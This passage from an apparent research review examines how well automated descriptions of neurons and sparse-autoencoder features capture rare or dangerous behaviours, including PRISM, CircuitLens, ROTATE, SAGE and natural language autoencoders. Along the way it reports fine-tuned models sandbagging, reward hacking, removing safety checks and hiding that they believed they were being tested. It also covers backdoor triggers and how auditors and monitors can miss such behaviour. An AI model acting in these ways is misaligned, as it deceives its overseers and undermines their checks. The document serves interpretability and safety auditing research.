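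The descriptions may also be more informative than those an auditor would normally have, because the researchers wrote them after learning what the features did. Feature 10, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in web text mainly to quotes from morally questionable characters. In one of its top examples, captured German airmen joke about firing at mansions. Another is a mock history of Texas during the Second World War. An explainer given only these two might have described the feature as "anecdotes about the Second World War". The chat examples are more revealing. In one, a user tells the model to play a career counselor with no regard for ethics or the law, and the feature also fires strongly on other jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona.

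In ordinary text, feature 10 fires when an unpleasant character is speaking. In the fine-tuned models, it is more active while the model answers users' questions, and steering GPT-4o with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. This doesn't seem to be a rare second mode, since "toxic speech" fairly describes both cases. But the description leaves out that the model itself can become the speaker. More examples from ordinary text would not fix this, because the description already fits ordinary text.

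Some of the other descriptions suggest the wrong kind of danger. Steering with feature 10 makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, whereas steering with feature 31, for sarcasm and satire, makes it state falsehoods. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks. The feature that was then most effective at making the model remove safety checks was one for descriptions of crimes, which a search for "sabotage" would probably miss. But a search for "deception" would have found the feature that was second most effective at making the model answer as if it had tools that it lacked.

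### Does an auditor need the descriptions to find the features?

The OpenAI researchers found the features by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, and used descriptions only at the end. When they ranked the features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 questions, feature 10 and three of the sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could read 100 descriptions in an hour and would probably notice "toxic speech". A vague description is much less of a problem when another method has already narrowed 2.1 million features to 100.

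Once researchers know what a feature does, they can monitor it without relying on its description. Feature 10 became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was bad. The feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model that learned to cheat at programming, which also scored 0% on the test.

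However, the researchers acknowledge that this audit was easy in several respects. They already knew what the bad behavior was, a model could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the features behind the behavior were likely to stand out. Feature 10 also missed some bad answers. It was not very active when GPT-4o, fine-tuned on answers and code written by people, gave some misaligned responses. Those responses were often slightly incoherent, and the researchers think they have a different cause.

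*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* partly replicated the basic result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found features for villain personas and gaslighting. Searching the feature descriptions for "villain" would have found at least some of these, so descriptions were more useful here than in the GPT-4o results. But the researchers again selected features by comparing the models before and after fine-tuning, so the study does not show how well a search alone would have worked.

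Later work suggests why training on apparently unrelated data might affect such features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning is more likely to cause emergent misalignment when the features of the training data have directions close to those of toxic features. Suppose a feature for reckless driving has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a toxic feature. If fine-tuning moves the internal state by 10 along the first direction, it also moves it by 3 along the second. Even if the description "reckless driving" were accurate, an auditor would have to compare the directions to discover the link.

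### Does fine-tuning create new functions?

Shone and Dunlap studied the same problem with neurons. They used models that researchers had deliberately trained to have faults, including emergent misalignment and a backdoor, which makes a model behave badly only when a particular trigger appears in its input. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining.

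This weakens the argument about rare functions. If the neurons behind a backdoor do much the same thing in ordinary text, a good description based on ordinary text should cover it. The auditor still has to recognize that an ordinary function has become dangerous. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever the prompt mentions the year 2031. It may already have had neurons for future years and neurons for insecure code, and fine-tuning only connected them. Both descriptions would be correct but would omit the connection. Testing every pair of neurons to find it would be hopeless in a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons and so about 105 billion pairs.

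Shone and Dunlap avoid most of this search because they can compare the finished model with the original. They used the differences to build auditing methods that find the trained behavior from the weights, and they report that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviors. An auditor with only the finished model would have a harder task.

Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning is closer to the original worry. Unlearning methods are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and those whose effects generalize appear to work through something like a backdoor. If some neurons fire mainly on hazardous questions in order to block the answer, a corpus of ordinary text would contain few examples of what they do. But the knowledge would still be in the model, and anyone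 who could switch those neurons off might recover it.

The same study tests, more directly than most, whether researchers can choose safety-relevant neurons by what they appear to do. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and the words they promote according to the J-lens. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar texts did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

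This is good evidence that information about what neurons do is useful for safety work. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions alone are useful, because the selection also used passages and promoted words. A test on harmful text in general is a poor way to detect rare modes, because missing one hardly lowers the score.

### Can a feature miss what its description covers?

Besides doing more than its description says, a component may also do less. *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains one way this happens, called feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on a special case because a more specific feature has taken over its role there.

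Suppose a model represents weapons by a direction u and nerve gas by a direction v, both of length 1 and at right angles. A text about rifles gives the internal state u. Nerve gas is also a weapon, so a text about it gives u + v. An SAE can represent these states in two ways:

- Without absorption, one feature has the direction u and fires on every weapon, including nerve gas. Another has the direction v and fires only on nerve gas. In a text about nerve gas, both features have an activation of 1, for a total of 2.
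- With absorption, the weapons feature fires on rifles but not on nerve gas. It can do this by measuring u and subtracting v, which gives 1 for rifles and 1 − 1 = 0 for nerve gas. The nerve gas feature has the combined direction (u + v)/√2 and an activation of √2, so the total is only about 1.41.

Both versions reconstruct the internal state perfectly, but SAE training penalizes total activation, so it favors the second. *A is for Absorption* proves that, in a simplified setting like this one, the penalty keeps falling as absorption increases, as long as the special case sometimes occurs. The proof explains why training would produce such gaps, but it doesn't show how often they affect dangerous topics.

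An explainer would probably describe the absorbed feature as "weapons", because it fires only on passages about weapons. The usual scores probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because random non-activating passages rarely mention nerve gas.

Someone who used this feature to monitor a model would get no warning when a user asked about nerve gas. This may be worse than finding no feature, because an auditor who has found a feature for weapons has little reason to keep looking. A search for "nerve gas" would find the more specific feature, but the auditor would have to think of that term first.

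Such gaps are easier to find than missing modes because a language model can write texts about many kinds of weapon, and the researcher can check which ones fail to activate the feature. Huang and colleagues' test for false positives works the same way.

### How well do features work in audits?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is about models that deliberately perform worse on tests than they could. One team prepared the models, and a second team, the blue team, tried to identify those that were sandbagging. The blue team did not use SAEs, because training them for each model would have taken a lot of time and effort. In follow-up experiments, the researchers applied Goodfire's existing SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and read the automated descriptions of features that stood out. They thought the presence of these features could be weak evidence that a model was knowingly making errors or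 holding back.

The researchers were divided on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team. One reason for caution is that they already knew which models were sandbagging when they read the descriptions, which makes a phrase about deliberate mistakes look more significant. It would also help to know how often honest models have similar features. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and such a feature stands out in 60% of sandbagging models and 30% of honest ones. Finding it would raise the probability only to about 18%.

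In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test that depended less on interpretation. They used SAE features to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that differed from the training examples. The features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that add up the numbers in a model's internal state after multiplying each by a learned weight.

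The probes read the same internal state as the SAE, so that state must have contained the information about harmful intent, but the SAE's features made it less usable. Even a perfect description of every feature would not restore information that the features had lost or scattered. However, the experiment does not test the descriptions themselves, and it cannot show whether rare modes caused the problem.

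Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similarly disappointing results on other tasks. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding poor-quality datasets and spurious correlations (patterns that happen to predict the right answer but are unrelated to the task), but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for safety and measures its progress on them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

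Someone who uses features to discover problems can reply that probes solve a different task. Training a probe for harmful intent requires examples of harmful intent, while an auditor may be looking for something nobody has thought to collect examples of. This reply is reasonable, and there is some evidence that reading a model's internal states can lead to discoveries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which describes single activations instead of components, reports cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. But an incomplete list of component descriptions is also less useful to an auditor who has no idea what to look for, because the auditor has no second source to check it against.

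### Could common, active components be enough?

The argument would matter much less if dangerous behavior mostly used components that fire often and strongly, because explainers describe those best. Some evidence suggests that it does. The Goodfire study that mentions the attack on Hugging Face found a clear internal signal in models while they were reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The signal was clear even though few passages on the web show an AI agent cheating on a task. The researchers trained probes that detect it, and they say the probes are efficient enough for monitoring at scale. Because they used trained probes, their result doesn't show whether a search of component descriptions would have found the signal.

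Safe behavior also seems to involve many neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5% of neurons in several language models as safety neurons. Overwriting only these neurons' activations with activations from another run (patching) restored over 90% of the models' safety performance on tests with harmful prompts. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 5% would be about 23,000 neurons, so safe behavior is very unlikely to depend on just a few obscure ones.

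The same study found that the key neurons for safety overlap considerably with those for helpfulness, but that the two require different patterns of activation. A description of one such neuron might include its role in giving useful answers but omit refusals. The omitted function would not be rarely used in the usual sense, because the neuron could be active in both cases. The two cases differ in the pattern across many neurons, which a list of separate descriptions does not record.

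Redundancy also makes one bad description less serious. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, defines safety neurons as those that cause the model to refuse harmful requests. When researchers silence one, others can compensate. So if a neuron's description omits its role in refusals, an auditor may still find the mechanism by examining another safety neuron.

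Suppose ten components contribute to a behavior, and each has a 20% chance, roughly the share in the OpenAI table, of getting a description that reveals its role. A search of the descriptions would miss any one component 80% of the time, but all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). This assumes that the descriptions fail independently, which is optimistic. If all ten components play their dangerous role on a kind of text that the corpus lacks, the search could miss every one.

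Redundancy also makes it harder to show that a component matters by removing it, as with the attention head L10H7. Testing larger groups of components would help, but *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports about a million candidate neurons, too many to test them all even one at a time. Tigges and colleagues found that most weak activations hardly affect average loss, but an average can hide severe failures on a few tokens.

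### Has anyone measured the risk directly?

None of these studies measured how often an unlabeled rare mode causes a harmful output. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioral tests do not handle well.

The persona features are the strongest evidence for the third step of the argument, because steering showed that features with harmless descriptions can make a model malicious. But those features seem to do the same thing in the misaligned model as in ordinary text. Absorption shows that descriptions can have gaps on dangerous subjects, but in that case the feature does less than its description implies and has no hidden function. A neuron that blocks hazardous answers after unlearning would be a better example of a rare function, if researchers could show that its description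 omits this role.

Researchers could measure the risk with existing methods. They would collect harmful outputs on unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks and long agentic tasks, and use attribution to find the components that contributed most to each output. They would then remove these components in groups, so that other components are less able to compensate, and confirm that the harmful output disappears. A judge who does not know why the components were chosen would read their descriptions, mixed with those of random components, and predict which components contributed to the harmful output. For each component the judge missed, the researchers would check whether its description omits the kind of input it fired on, or covers that input but does not predict the component's effect.

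If none of 300 randomly chosen harmful outputs depended on an omitted mode, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true share of such outputs was below about 1%, at least for inputs of the same kind. They should also run the test on harmless outputs from equally unusual inputs. If descriptions failed as often for those outputs, the problem would be unusual text in general, and using a wider choice of texts would probably improve safety more than searching specifically for dangerous features.

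## Do several descriptions, or tested ones, do better?

A wider choice of texts helps only if the description can cover what they show. Researchers have therefore tried giving each component several descriptions. They have also had a language model test its descriptions in experiments before choosing one. Both changes improve descriptions on some measures, but the published tests provide little evidence about rare modes.

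### Can a formula replace a phrase?

The simplest way to add a second mode to a description is to use the word "or". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe neurons with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied a network that recognizes scenes, using photographs in which people had labeled every region with concepts from a list of 1,105. For each neuron, they marked the image locations with the strongest 0.5% of its activations, then searched for the formula whose locations best matched these, as measured by intersection over union (IoU). The search starts with single concepts and keeps the best ten, then extends each with another concept and again keeps the best ten.

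Formulas of up to ten concepts had an average IoU of 0.099, compared with 0.059 for the best single concept. This is 68% higher, but the overlap is still only about a tenth of the locations that the formula or the neuron covers. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring". The ten-concept formula adds volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and several others, and excludes football fields. A reader can see from this list that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, a description that is more accurate than "bullring" and shorter than the formula. Another neuron's formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas think it detects vertical rails, which were not among the available concepts.

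A formula with several concepts doesn't always mean that a neuron fires for unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones.

Formulas have one advantage for rare modes: the search compares exact labels, so there is no judge model whose mistakes could hide a small improvement. If a corpus had labels for both chess notation and sock patterns, "chess notation" would have an IoU of 0.99 with the chess component, and "chess notation OR sock patterns" would have an IoU of 1. The search would find this improvement, but it can only find modes that are labeled in the corpus. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate neuron descriptions, points out that the method needs images with labeled regions and mainly suits convolutional neurons. Mu and Andreas also applied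 it to a text model, using individual words and parts of speech as concepts. A program can label these automatically, but the formulas then cover little beyond vocabulary and grammar.

The original formulas also ignore weaker activations, unlike La Rosa and colleagues' later version. Neither version describes a neuron's effect on the output.

### How does PRISM produce five descriptions?

Language models can write descriptions without a fixed list of concepts. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, use one to write five descriptions for each component. PRISM has four steps:

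1. Run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and calculate the component's average activation on each. Sample 1,000 excerpts from the top 1%, spread evenly from the 99th to the 100th percentile.
2. Compute an embedding for each excerpt and sort the excerpts into five clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest of five centers.
3. Give the explainer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets. It writes one short description per cluster.
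4. Compute embeddings for the five descriptions and average the cosine similarities between them. A low average suggests that the component is polysemantic.

Kopf and colleagues applied PRISM to neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. The neuron's new descriptions include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns". These sound like different modes, but the differences may partly arise because PRISM clusters whole excerpts. A neuron for the word "however" could get one cluster of political news and another of recipes. The brackets might help the explainer notice the shared word, but it is instructed to give overarching concepts and not to quote words from the texts.

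Averaging over 512 tokens also favors components that are active throughout a text. If a neuron fires once with an activation of 20 and is otherwise at zero, its average is 0.04. An excerpt in which its activation is 0.05 on every token would rank higher.

The large sample makes it much more likely that a rare mode is included. If the chess component fires equally strongly on chess and socks, about ten of the 1,000 excerpts will be sock patterns. But they probably won't get their own cluster. K-means groups excerpts to reduce the total squared distance between them and their cluster centers. If the socks are centered at a squared distance of 1 from the center of the chess excerpts, giving the ten sock patterns their own cluster lowers the total by about 10. If the 990 chess excerpts have an average squared distance of 0.4 from their center, they contribute 396 to the total. A split that reduces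 this by just 5% lowers the total by about 20, so k-means will divide chess into openings and endgames before it separates the socks. PRISM can therefore recover a second mode that makes up a large share of the strong activations, but it could easily miss one that makes up 1%.

### Do five descriptions beat one?

Kopf and colleagues score descriptions with a method adapted from *CoSy*. Gemini writes ten texts that fit a description, and the researchers compare the component's average activation on these with its average on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5. The single descriptions in the table come from Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL, and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output-centered work for the other models. Each row covers about 60 components.

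| Components | Best of five PRISM descriptions | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features (Gemma Scope) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best PRISM description of a GPT-2 XL neuron scores far higher than an older method's single description, but the comparison is unfair because it uses the best of PRISM's five descriptions. In a control experiment, Kopf and colleagues replaced each neuron's descriptions with ones written for other neurons. The best of these five still scored 0.65 on average, about the same as a single description of the right neuron. The average PRISM description also scored 0.65, so one chosen at random is, on average, no better than the older method's.

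The right descriptions beat the wrong ones by 0.20 for the best of five and 0.13 for the average, so PRISM's descriptions contain information about GPT-2 XL. But the benchmark doesn't test whether five descriptions cover more of a neuron's behavior than one. A single accurate description is enough for a high best-of-five score, even if the other four are wrong. If a neuron had five modes and PRISM described all of them correctly, texts written from any of the five descriptions should activate it, so the average would also be high. The average of 0.65 suggests that several of the five are often wrong, or describe inputs that activate the neuron only slightly. A direct test would count how many new activating passages fit at least one of the five descriptions, and compare that with how many fit a single description as long as the five combined.

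For SAE features, PRISM has no clear advantage. On Gemma Scope, single descriptions scored slightly higher, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. PRISM descriptions there averaged below 0.5, although even random descriptions should reach 0.5. This may be because the paper's formula counts a comparison as a success only if the matching text activates the feature more. Ties therefore count as failures, and they should be common because SAE features are often exactly zero. If a feature is zero on 60% of both matching and non-matching text, 36% of comparisons are ties, and a random description would score only 0.32. If the researchers used the formula as written, the scores for SAE features are too low, and they don't support the paper's conclusion that neurons can be interpreted more reliably than SAE features.

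PRISM also writes five descriptions whether a component has one mode or ten, and relies on their similarity to tell these cases apart. For Llama, a neuron's five descriptions were often hardly more similar to one another than random descriptions. The average score of 0.52 suggests that many of the descriptions are wrong, which is a simpler explanation than the neurons being extremely polysemantic.

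To check the results against human judgment, one of the paper's authors described the clusters of six components without seeing Gemini's descriptions, and rated how varied each component was. The ratings correlated highly with PRISM's similarity scores. For one neuron, both the author and Gemini mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the author also listed separation and encryption, while Gemini listed recollection and personal experiences. This is weak evidence because it comes from one annotator and six components. The annotator also saw the same clusters as Gemini, so the check could not test whether the clusters themselves were good.

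Because PRISM samples only the top 1% of activations, it leaves out weak ones. In a further test on GPT-2 XL, Kopf and colleagues took excerpts from each quarter of the activation range. The best-of-five score was 0.85 for the top quarter and 0.69 for the bottom one, not much above the 0.65 for wrong descriptions. However, even a correct description of weakly activating inputs should score low on this test, because texts that fit it will activate the neuron only weakly.

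### What made the component fire?

Another way to separate modes is to group examples by what caused the activation, as Tigges and colleagues do, instead of by subject. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Alex Foote does this with the neuron's own weights. The neuron embedding of an example is

e = h ⊙ w,

where h is the internal state that the neuron receives, w is its input weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors number by number. Adding up the numbers in e is the next step in computing the activation, so e records how much each part of the internal state contributed.

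Suppose that w = (1, 1, 0), and that two texts produce the states (3, 0, 4) and (0, 3, 4). The neuron embeddings e are then (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and the numbers in each add up to 3. The states have a cosine similarity of 0.64, but only because of the last number, which has a weight of 0 in w. The embeddings have a similarity of 0, so the neuron fired for two different reasons.

Foote merges examples into clusters until the remaining clusters are more than 0.5 apart, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so the number of clusters is not fixed in advance and a small group can remain separate. Across the neurons of GPT-2 small, using neuron embeddings instead of the internal states alone reduced the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73.

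The method separated one neuron's two behaviors even though the main one outnumbered the second by almost 50 to 1. This is the best example here of a method that recovers a rare behavior. However, with at most 100 examples per neuron, that ratio leaves an explainer only about two examples of the rare behavior. The method also excludes examples below 75% of the neuron's maximum activation and does not measure effects on the output. Finally, the clusters depend on the coordinates of the internal state. Rotating the coordinates of both h and w would leave the neuron's activation unchanged but could produce different clusters.

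Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, look further back for the cause. Their method, CircuitLens, works on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a whole layer of neurons using sparse features. This makes it possible to calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one. CircuitLens has five steps:

1. Sample 100 passages from 20 bands of a feature's activation range, with extra weight on bands that contain few passages.
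2. For each passage, find the earlier features that contributed most to the activation, and the earlier tokens that did so through attention heads.
3. Group passages that share many of the same contributors, and leave the rest as outliers.
4. Give the explainer only the tokens that mattered in each group, and have it describe the group.
5. Merge these descriptions into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

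The average number of groups per feature in Gemma-2-2B ranged from 1.05 in layer 0 to 4.5 in layer 7. One feature in layer 21 fires on common words such as "and", "our" and "the" in medical texts, where it helps the model produce names of body parts. After "flexion in", for example, the model continues with "knee". The same feature also activates on passages involving dashes. According to the researchers, when a feature has a dominant mode, methods based on activations alone almost always find only that mode.

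The table compares CircuitLens with a standard method based on top-activating examples. Clarity measures how well texts written from the description activate the feature, and purity measures whether the feature fires mainly on inputs that fit the description. If a description omits a mode, purity should be lower. Each figure averages the results reported for ten layers.

| Method | Text used to write descriptions | Clarity | Purity |
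|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, strongest activations | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| CircuitLens, whole activation range | 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens, strongest activations | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Knowing which tokens caused the activation clearly helps, since CircuitLens had much higher clarity when both methods used the same text. There is less evidence that sampling the whole range helps. That version had lower purity than the standard method in all ten layers, possibly because it used about a hundredth as much text.

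CircuitLens is also likely to miss a very rare mode, because a group needs at least three passages. If 1% of passages belong to a mode, a random sample of 100 will include three or more of them only about 8% of the time. The last step also merges the group descriptions into one sentence. Merging made descriptions worse in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, so keeping them separate might be better.

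### Can the weights alone reveal the modes?

All of the methods so far depend on a corpus. ROTATE, from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), divides a neuron's weights into parts without running any text through the model.

Like VocabProj, ROTATE multiplies a weight vector w by the matrix U to get a score for every token. If a neuron is about one concept, a few tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to zero. Kurtosis measures this as the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴, minus 3, for scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It is 0 for normally distributed scores, and about 95 if 1% of tokens score 1 and all others score 0. Neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept mostly had high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the typical one had higher kurtosis than 90% of neurons in the same layers.

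To find one concept in a mixed neuron, ROTATE looks for a vector v that has high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction to w. It does so by minimizing

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. It then hides the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search finds something else, and repeats this 50 times. Each result is called a vocabulary channel.

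ROTATE needs no corpus, so it doesn't matter how often a mode appears in ordinary text. It can also describe both the positive and negative activations of a neuron. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it has positive activations on technical text about positive and negative values, such as comparisons in computer code. It has even larger negative activations on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE's channels for this neuron include "negative, positive" and "until", and those from the output weights indicate that negative activations promote words like "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

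Avrahamy and colleagues tested how much of a neuron's behavior the channels cover. For each neuron, they took 100 of the 1,000 inputs that activated it most strongly and found the channel that best matched each input. A judge model then had to pick the best explanation of the input from that channel's description and four descriptions from other neurons, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge chose correctly 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 49% for descriptions of SAE features matched to the same neurons. If the judge guesses whenever no description seems to fit, the channels explain only about 36% to 50% of these inputs.

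Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights reduced the neuron's activation to almost zero on the inputs matched to that channel, and hardly changed it on others. This is some evidence that channels are separate modes. But the researchers had matched each input to the channel it aligned with most, so removing that channel was bound to have a large effect on those inputs.

They also combined the channels into two descriptions per neuron, one for each pole, and compared them with Choi and colleagues' descriptions. For each activating example, a judge chose the description that explained it better. The judge chose ROTATE's description 63% to 69% of the time on examples ranked from 100th to 500th in activation strength, which suggests that ROTATE helps with moderate activations. But the test uses only activating examples, so it doesn't penalize a description for being too broad, and a description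 compiled from dozens of channels may well be broad.

ROTATE can only find functions that correspond to words. Avrahamy and colleagues note that some neurons regulate the model's confidence or respond to a token's position, and ROTATE is not designed to describe these.

### What does testing a description add?

A description based on examples is a guess until someone tries it on new text. Goodfire's agents test their guesses on neurons, and *SAGE*, by Han, Xu and colleagues, does so for SAE features. GPT-5 plays all the roles:

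1. It reads a feature's ten top-activating examples and proposes four hypotheses about what the feature responds to.
2. It writes a test text for each hypothesis, and the researchers' program records how strongly the feature fires on it.
3. It accepts the hypothesis if the activation is as strong as predicted, or rejects it after repeated failures. If the hypothesis is partly right, GPT-5 refines it. If the result contradicts it, GPT-5 can mark it as refuted, which means keeping it for now and writing a different test to find out what went wrong.
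4. When it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or reached the limit on rounds, it combines the accepted ones into a final description, which can have several parts.

Neuronpedia describes one feature of Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", but the feature fires only on "can't". Another feature, in Gemma-2-2B, fires on locks in computer code, which programs use to coordinate simultaneous tasks. SAGE confirmed this in several programming languages and found that the feature doesn't fire on "He turned the lock on the door."

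The table compares SAGE with descriptions that GPT-5 wrote in one pass from the same examples, following Neuronpedia's method. Each result is an average over the four layers tested in that model. Generative accuracy is the share of texts written from the description that activate the feature to at least half the maximum seen in the ten examples. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score.

| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
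|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy improved in all twelve layers, so chance is an unlikely explanation despite the small sample. The result for any one layer is much less certain because it comes from only ten features. One feature going from complete failure to complete success would raise its layer's average by 0.1.

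SAGE brings a much larger improvement in writing texts that activate the feature, which is part of its own procedure, than in predictive accuracy. This fits the "can't" example, where testing corrected a description that was too broad. But like Ma and colleagues' refinement method, SAGE is unlikely to add a mode that its examples don't show, and all its hypotheses come from ten top-activating examples. Even if it did propose a weak mode, that mode could never reach half the maximum activation.

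Increasing the number of initial hypotheses from five to fifteen raised predictive accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.667, and the researchers say many of the additional hypotheses were redundant. However, a simulation score would hardly change even if one of them had identified a rare mode.

### What do the extra descriptions cost?

The published computing times allow a rough comparison. The last column gives the estimated time for 459,000 components, the number of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

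| Method | Reported time on one GPU | Estimate for 459,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 9 minutes per component | 69,000 hours |
| CircuitLens, inputs only | 5 hours once, then 8 hours per 1,000 features | 3,700 hours |
| ROTATE | 6.7 hours per layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 210 hours |

These times come from different models and GPUs. PRISM's time could probably fall a lot if researchers ran the corpus once and recorded every component together. ROTATE's time may be too low, since Avrahamy and colleagues also report a time per search that implies a total about four times as long. ROTATE's time also excludes describing the channels. A language model would have to write about 23 million descriptions to cover all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, assuming 25 channels from each of two weight vectors per neuron, as in the ROTATE paper's comparison of descriptions.

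SAGE's compute goes mainly to the language model, which processes about 26,500 tokens per round. At five rounds per feature, describing all the features of an SAE with 131,000 features would take about 17 billion tokens.

More descriptions also mean more reading and more false matches. If each description has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a search by accident, a search of Llama 3.1 8B returns about 460 false matches with one description per neuron and about 2,300 with five. The extra descriptions help the search find more of the right components, but someone has to sort those from the additional false matches.

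Additional descriptions can also split one concept into several. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that fires on color words and sometimes on materials. With their usual settings, CircuitLens put white clothes in one group and green or black containers in another, and treated white flowers and a gray mouse as outliers. With a slightly looser setting, it put all of these in one group, which the researchers consider a clearer interpretation. Counting groups under the usual settings would suggest that this feature is polysemantic, so some of the 4.5 groups per feature in layer 7 may also be parts of a single concept.

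One case in *SAGE* is harder to judge. The paper's description of one Qwen3-4B feature has two parts, the word "amnesty" and a set of words that includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The four words are unrelated in meaning, but all contain the letters m, s and t in that order, so the feature might respond to a single spelling pattern. More tests with invented words could settle this. An explainer given PRISM's prompt, which asks for overarching concepts, would probably miss the pattern.

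The slower methods are more practical when researchers have already chosen which components to study. For a shortlist of 100 features, like the one in OpenAI's persona study, PRISM would need about 15 GPU-hours, and an auditor could read the 500 descriptions in a day. But someone who searches descriptions to find components to study needs good descriptions of all of them, including those nobody has reason to suspect.

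## Would describing each activation avoid the loss?

All of these methods produce a permanent description, which has to fit a component on every text. Researchers can instead describe the model's whole internal state at one moment, while it reads or writes one particular word. If the chess component fires on a sock pattern, its permanent description is still "chess notation", but a description of the internal state at that word can mention knitting. (Papers on this approach call the whole state, a vector of several thousand numbers, an activation.)

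The best-developed version is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Like an SAE, it compresses an internal state and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text instead of a list of active features, so nobody has to label the features afterwards. The text can also be much longer than a component's description, and it has to describe only one internal state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry up to about 8,300 bits, roughly 30 times as much as a twenty-word description.

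### How does a natural language autoencoder work?

An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an internal state in place of one of the words in its prompt, and writes a text that the researchers call an explanation. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and tries to produce the original state. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five things that a language model would most need to keep track of at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the internal states, and the reconstructor learns to predict the states from the lists.
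2. The verbalizer then writes its own explanations and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor comes to the original state. This is reinforcement learning. The reconstructor learns from its errors at the same time, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the first stage.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If h is an internal state, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average state,

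FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over many states. Always guessing the average state gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first stage of training usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the three Claude models tested.

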